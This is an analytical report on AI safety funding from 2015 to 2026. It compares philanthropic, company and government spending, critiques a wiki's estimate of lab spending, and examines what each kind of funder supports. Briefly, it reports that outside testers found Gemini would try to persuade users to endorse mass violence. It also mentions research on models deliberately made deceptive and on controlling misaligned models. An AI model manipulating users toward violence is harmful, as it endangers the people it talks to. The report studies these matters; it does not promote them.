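Companies are the largest source of funding in 2025 on the middle estimates, but the order depends on whether the total includes the computing that labs use for safety research, and on whether it includes philanthropic grants for governance, forecasting and training. The narrow definition includes those grants, though some readers would not regard them as safety research.

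It is hard to say how much of the $507 million went to technical work. In a run of 23 Open Philanthropy grants from early 2025, 17% of the money was for technical research and evaluation, which would imply about $85 million. That is almost certainly too low, because the 2025 grant to Redwood Research and one request for technical proposals would come to about $76 million on their own. In McAleese's headcount, 51% of the people at nonprofits and universities do technical work, which gives a rough estimate of $260 million, though technical researchers probably cost more than their colleagues because they use more computing.

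The table shows the largest source under each combination and its share of the total. Government institutes stay at $140 million, and public grants and universities at $10 million.

| Philanthropy counted | Companies: staff only, $106m | Companies: middle value, $630m | Companies: high value, $1,140m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants, $507m | Philanthropy, 66% | Companies, 49% | Companies, 63% |
| Technical only, by headcount, $260m | Philanthropy, 50% | Companies, 61% | Companies, 74% |
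| Technical only, by the 23 grants, $85m | Government, 41% | Companies, 73% | Companies, 83% |

Companies come first in all six combinations that include computing. Philanthropy leads only when the company figure is limited to staff, and even then not if as few of the grants were technical as in the early sample. The European AI Office is mostly a regulator, so it would be inconsistent to leave out governance grants but count the office's whole budget. Counting only its safety unit would lower the government figure to roughly $115 million, but government would still come first in the bottom left cell.

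The staff-only column is hard to defend as a measure of what safety work costs, because a lab's safety researchers need computing for most of their experiments. Its one advantage is that it doesn't depend on how Anthropic classifies its own work. Foundation money also pays for some computing, so a fair comparison should include computing on both sides.

Companies probably spent the most on AI safety in 2025. Counting 110 staff and only Anthropic's computing, however, they spent about $366 million, well below philanthropy's $507 million. To close the gap, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each have had to use a little over a quarter as much computing for safety as Anthropic. That seems likely for companies of their size, but neither has published anything that would confirm it.

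Anthropic's 6% could also be too high. If only a third of what the company calls safety work met the narrow definition, the middle value for companies would fall from $630 million to about $280 million, and philanthropy would lead again. The 6% also comes from a single week in July 2026, long after the year in question. Companies probably spent more than philanthropy, but one more disclosure could reverse the order.

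Counting grants when they are committed also makes philanthropy's share look larger. If Coefficient's grants were spread over two years, foundations and private donors would have provided about $415 million in 2025, and companies would need less computing to overtake them.

### Which trends hold up

Total funding rose from 2023 to 2025 under every set of assumptions. It would go from about $370 million to about $640 million even if every source had its highest value in 2023 and its lowest in 2025. Growth from 2025 to 2026 is less certain, because the highest total for 2025 is about $1.96 billion and the lowest for 2026 is about $1.78 billion. But with the same assumptions in both years, the total grows strongly, provided that philanthropists meet their forecasts.

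Philanthropy's lead in the early years also looks solid, with more than half of the counted money in every combination from 2015 to 2021. Public grants could change this only under a very broad definition of academic safety work, like the one behind the *Overview*'s $64 million. That figure would exceed the middle value for philanthropy in each of those years.

Government institutes' share of funding falls between 2025 and 2026 whichever estimate of company spending is used, because DSIT had planned a smaller budget for the British institute in 2026/27 while private money grew. It falls from 18% to 7% if companies are counted by staff alone, and from 11% to 4% on the middle values. The fall from 2023 to 2025 is less certain. If Britain spent only $20 million in 2023, the government share that year was 15%, below the 18% for 2025 under the staff-only count.

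The rise of the companies does not survive. The middle values show their share going from 20% in 2023 to 49% in 2025, but the 2023 figure includes only the modest computing that a nonprofit could afford, while the 2025 figure includes the labs' own estimated use. Counting staff alone in all three years gives a very different picture:

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' share, middle values | 20% | 49% | 51% |
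| Companies' share, staff only | 20% | 14% | 17% |
| Philanthropy's share, middle values | 50% | 39% | 45% |
| Philanthropy's share, companies counted by staff only | 50% | 66% | 76% |

Philanthropy's share falls under one method and rises under the other. The staff-only row has its own flaw because it draws on three different headcounts, and Olson's included many people McAleese's method would have missed.

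The best evidence of real growth at the companies is Anthropic's computing bill, which rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If safety took 6% of research computing in both periods, its cost rose fivefold, from about $71 million to $356 million. Philanthropic giving is expected to triple between 2025 and 2026, so Anthropic's safety computing probably grew faster than philanthropy. This would be wrong if the company had devoted a larger percentage of its smaller 2025 total to safety.

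Most of Anthropic's 2025 computing bill fell in the second half of the year. Extrapolating from the first half would therefore put the company's spending on safety computing at about $140 million, roughly half the estimate used here.

### The figure of $400 million to $700 million

Some accounts of the field say that frontier labs spend $400 million to $700 million a year on safety. The range appears in *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page with estimates for 2025:

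| Source | Wiki's estimate | Middle value above |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | $400m–$700m | $630m |
| Philanthropy | $150m–$250m | $507m |
| Government | $100m–$200m | $140m |
| Universities | $50m–$100m | $10m |
| **Total** | **$700m–$1.25bn** | **about $1.29bn** |

The wiki's range for the labs includes the middle value, but this is weak support. About two fifths of the $630 million depends on a guess about how much computing OpenAI and Google DeepMind use. Other methods give other answers:

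| Method for 2025 | Company spending | Inside $400m–$700m? |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's model with 2023 inputs | $19m–$54m | No |
| Staff on McAleese's 2025 list | $106m | No |
| Staff in Olson's count | $360m | No |
| McAleese's staff and Anthropic's computing | $366m | No |
| Olson's staff and Anthropic's computing | $620m | Yes |
| Olson's staff, and equal computing at three labs | $1,140m | No |

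Only one method in this list gives a result inside the range, and it assumes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI used no computing for safety, which can't be true. The middle value also falls inside the range, but only with McAleese's lower headcount and the guess of a half.

No company accounts support the range either. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus didn't disclose how much the company spends on safety research and called the returns unclear. The article also supports EconoTimes' reading of Anthropic's July computing figures over Bloomberg's.

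The wiki page lists interpretability, training from human feedback, evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) as the labs' main safety work. Routine feedback training mostly makes products better to use, so a good part of the wiki's total might not count under the narrow definition. Even if that total is accurate, the range could be roughly right for a wider definition but too high for the narrow one.

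The growth rate on the page is a better test because it can be compared with other years. According to the wiki, spending by the labs was growing by 40% to 50% a year. Applying 45% growth to the 2025 estimate gives lab spending of $190 million to $330 million in 2023, at least three times the top of McAleese's range, and $580 million to about $1 billion in 2026. Anthropic's safety staff and computing alone would cost about $790 million in 2026, so the upper end would leave little more than $200 million for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI together. By Olson's count, OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, who would cost about $190 million without any computing.

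*Safety Research & Resources*, a related wiki page, has a similar problem with its headcounts. It gives the growth in safety researchers as 25% a year, but its own figures, about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, imply 40%. Its figures for 2023 and 2024, 650 and 900, lie almost on a straight line between those two. They look interpolated, since McAleese published counts only for 2022 and 2025.

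The spending table's range for 2025, $106 million to $1.14 billion, reflects how little the labs have disclosed. Later copies of the table repeat this range but add no evidence for it.

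## What each kind of funder will and will not pay for

Foundations and frontier labs tend to pay for different work, which a table of funding shares does not show. Total funding can therefore grow while some topics lose their only funder.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Foundations and private donors pay for most of the field's nonprofits, including policy groups and training programmes. In late 2024 Todd, who had just helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, estimated that more than half of this money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna (*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*). McAleese's tally for 2024 supports the estimate, since 72% of the philanthropic money it counted came from Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures. Other donors whom Open Philanthropy advised may have given some of that, but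 probably not enough to bring Good Ventures below half.

Todd also listed the work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding or did not fully fund. The categories are Todd's own.

| Kind of work | Examples | Good Ventures in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Foundation for American Innovation | Had stopped funding many |
| Questions beyond alignment | Whether AI systems can feel, how to regulate explosive growth | Had stopped |
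| The rationality community, a movement devoted to better reasoning | LessWrong, Lightcone, MIRI | Had stopped |
| High school outreach | Non-trivial | Had stopped |
| Think tanks outside the US | Probably more than 20, wary of seeming under American influence | Funded few, or only in part |
| Technical nonprofits | FAR.AI | Funded, but probably too little |
| Work below its funding bar | Most agent foundations research, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | Did not fund |
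| Political campaigns | | Foundations can't contribute |

Good Ventures explained its cuts by saying that adding causes so quickly "has stretched us too thin", because each one took up its leaders' time. It put the cuts at less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Moskovitz added publicly that attention, stress and political influence were tighter limits than money. He also worried that research on digital minds would lead people to link AI safety with "Terminator scenarios".

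If AI was one of those focus areas, 10% of Open Philanthropy's $168 million in AI commitments for 2024 would be at most about $17 million a year. A cut that is small for the donor can still be very large for a grantee, since Todd wrote that organisations often received 80% of their funding from Good Ventures. If a group with a $1 million budget lost that 80%, it would have $200,000 left, and its other donors would have to give five times as much to replace the loss.

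Other funders covered part of the gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out over $19 million in the round that Todd worked on, above the initial target of $5 million to $15 million. Todd said this still left gaps and estimated that groups in the affected categories had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. In 2025 Longview supported American policy advocacy and research on digital sentience, according to *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*.

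Good Ventures has since reopened some of the areas it had stopped funding. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work case by case.

It is unclear how much the exit from right-of-center policy work reduced that work. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, confirmed that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some of it. But he said his team at Open Philanthropy recommended such grants to other donors, and that millions of dollars were available for the few good proposals it found. A critic replied that the foundation's reluctance discouraged people from starting such groups. Both could be right, because the main donor's known preferences may have caused the shortage of proposals.

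The field still depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which provided most of the 2025 giving in Manifund's table. Because Coefficient now directs more money from other donors, its share overstates Good Ventures' own. Some grantees have also found more funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's main supporters, though the list doesn't show how evenly they share the cost.

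### What company researchers publish

Frontier labs mainly pay for research by their own staff on their own models. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by research approach and judged whether reputation, regulation and the chance to make products more useful would push companies to do more of each kind.

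| Approach | Papers | Companies' expected effort |
|---|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 | Stays high |
| Interpretability | 19 | Stays high |
| Robustness | 10 | Stays high |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Stays high |
| Honesty, power-seeking, and removing dangerous knowledge | 8 | Rises somewhat |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Rises somewhat |
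| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Stays low |
| Model organisms | 1 | Stays low |
| Safety when AI systems interact | 0 | Stays low |

Model organisms are simple models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it and test remedies. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would avoid this work because it could alarm the public and encourage regulation. A company that can be shown to have known about a danger could also be easier to sue for negligence. With interacting systems, the problem is that nobody may know whose system caused a failure.

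The count leaves out unpublished work and some published work. For example, Google DeepMind had done research on how AI systems cooperate, but none of it met the search criteria. The figures are also more than two years old. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, AI agents repaired ten known faults in small models. This is close to research on model organisms, so at least one company has kept working in that area. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this possibility because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach.

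Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, took a larger sample and looked at what happens after companies release their models. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities. They used a language model to identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

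They then searched all the titles and abstracts for keywords on eight subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched (67 of 1,527, after the adjustment for authorship), compared with 6% of the universities' papers (217 of 3,578). Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect by the companies, but the universities' share was only slightly higher.

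Companies produced 24 papers on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, compared with 28 from universities. On misinformation, they produced only eight, compared with 53 from universities. Customers notice inaccurate answers, so companies have a commercial reason to study them, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. Companies produced only six papers on sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour, and neither group produced any on addiction or on the relationships that people form with chatbots.

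A keyword search misses papers that describe a subject in other words. Most of the eight subjects also fall outside the narrow definition, so these results are better evidence of gaps in the broad field than in the narrow one. Research on bias, which the companies had largely left to universities by the end of the period, is outside the narrow definition too.

Universities pay mainly for professors' time, students and buildings. Companies hold the logs of conversations with their models, the reports of safety incidents and the data used to adjust the models, and university researchers can't see the logs. A university can pay a researcher to study whether a chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it, but without the logs the researcher may have only public tests and small groups of volunteers.

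### The British institute's change of remit

Governments mainly pay for testing advanced models and for research grants, and ministers can change what their institutes study. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, did so in February 2025, when he renamed the AI Safety Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would handle those subjects through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

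The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the interior ministry. Kyle listed fraud, child sexual abuse, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons among the crimes of concern. He kept the risk of people losing control of AI systems in the institute's remit.

People disagreed about how much had changed. Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute had previously focused partly on misinformation and bias. Fortune (2025) reported that its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had focused on security from the start. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Kyle as saying the work "won't change", and also quoted a critic at the Ada Lovelace Institute. The AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with a defence laboratory, arguing that weaknesses in advanced AI systems could themselves threaten national security.

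No published budget shows what the institute had spent on bias, so outsiders can't tell how much money moved away from that work. The new remit makes it more reasonable to count the institute's whole budget under the narrow definition, although research on fraud belongs under the broad one.

In 2026 Founders Pledge wrote that political support for the institute had weakened and that a government could dismantle it quickly. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for polling and press work to defend Britain's safety institutions. In October the government promised an extra £120 million, which suggests that the danger, at least to the budget, was smaller than Founders Pledge feared.

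### Independence from companies and from one foundation

A lab that pays for outside research can avoid subjects that might embarrass it, and researchers who hope for another grant may soften their criticism. Companies also have leverage because they control access. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships typically offer very limited access and require the company's approval before publication. They also point out that a company's logs may contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation that it does not want to publicize.

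Companies reply that they alone can supply the most advanced models and the computing to study them. OpenAI made this argument when it announced its gift to the Alignment Project, but it also said that labs have no special advantage in many kinds of useful research, such as conceptual and theoretical work. It added that outside ideas would matter most if today's methods stopped working as AI advanced.

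The companies' reply is strong for unreleased models, very large training experiments and usage logs, but weaker for released models, which outsiders can test without permission. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those subjects by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI and so has a reason to praise it, but the case shows how an outside group can find a fault that a company's own testing missed.

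Companies could give researchers access to logs and unreleased models without funding them or having a veto over what they publish. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved academics limited samples of privacy-protected data, while accredited auditors see more and regulators can demand the rest. Researchers and companies would both need legal protection. Companies have little reason to offer this access voluntarily, so it would probably take a law.

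Open Philanthropy called the reliance on Good Ventures a structural risk when the foundation announced its exits. If the foundation misjudges a research approach, few other donors can correct the mistake. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so some people doubt that his grantees feel free to criticise AI companies.

Muehlhauser answered this doubt with a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticised frontier labs. He had to correct it because two of the people were journalists at Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. The list still shows that grantees criticise the labs, but not whether they feel free to criticise the donor. A critic in the same discussion accepted that Open Philanthropy worked with people who criticised it, but thought a group could lose its grant for attacking Good Ventures or Moskovitz. To test this, an analyst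 would need data on both rejected and successful applications.

### Influence on findings

The studies of company papers are about which subjects companies choose to research. A funder could leave a whole subject unstudied and still publish accurate results on everything else, so showing that funders influence findings would require different evidence.

An analyst could start by comparing studies that test the same model with the same method but have different funders. If company-funded groups regularly found fewer dangers, their funding might be the cause. Comparing studies of different models would prove little, because companies may give their grantees newer models with better safeguards.

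Missing results can mislead even when every published paper is correct. If a company funds 20 studies, eight find serious faults, and six of those eight are never published, the public sees 14 studies, two of which found serious faults. The rate appears to be 14% when it is actually 40%. To detect this, outsiders would need a list of every project from the day it was funded, with the planned tests recorded in advance. It would also help to see any contracts that let the funder delay or block publication, and drafts from before and after the company's review.

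Neither Delaney and colleagues nor Strauss and colleagues made such comparisons.

### Whether joint programmes add money

Funders often present a joint programme as a way to raise the total, but one funder's money may replace another's. The share of a contribution that is truly additional is

**(total spending with the contribution − total spending without it) ÷ the contribution**

Suppose a government plans to spend £10 million on a programme and a company offers £5 million. If the government keeps to its plan, the programme has £15 million, so the whole gift is additional. If the government cuts its share to £7 million, the total is £12 million, and only £2 million of the gift (40%) is additional. Published accounts would show a £12 million programme with a company partner, and outsiders would not know about the £10 million plan unless the government had announced it first.

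OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project probably let the project fund more proposals, since many on the shortlist received nothing. The gift would pay for about 12 grants of average size. It can't explain why the institute's core budget was flat, because the government set that budget in June 2025, months before the gift. But OpenAI might otherwise have given the money to another outside group or spent it on its own safety staff, in which case the gift added no money to the field as a whole.

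When the Survival and Flourishing Fund promises money only if a group raises more elsewhere, the condition may attract new donors, or it may reward gifts that were coming anyway. In 2023 Open Philanthropy switched from funding the Long-Term Future Fund directly to matching other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. Comparing the Long-Term Future Fund's income from other donors before and after the change would give some evidence of which happened, though the collapse of FTX the previous autumn affected donors at the same time.

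Philanthropy can also replace public money without a formal match. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI and Apart Research a total of $700,000 for work on manipulation tests for the EU AI Office, which lacked the capacity to produce them before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The grants probably gave the Office tests it would not otherwise have had in time. But if the Office leaves such tests out of later budgets because charities will pay for them, similar grants will replace public money.
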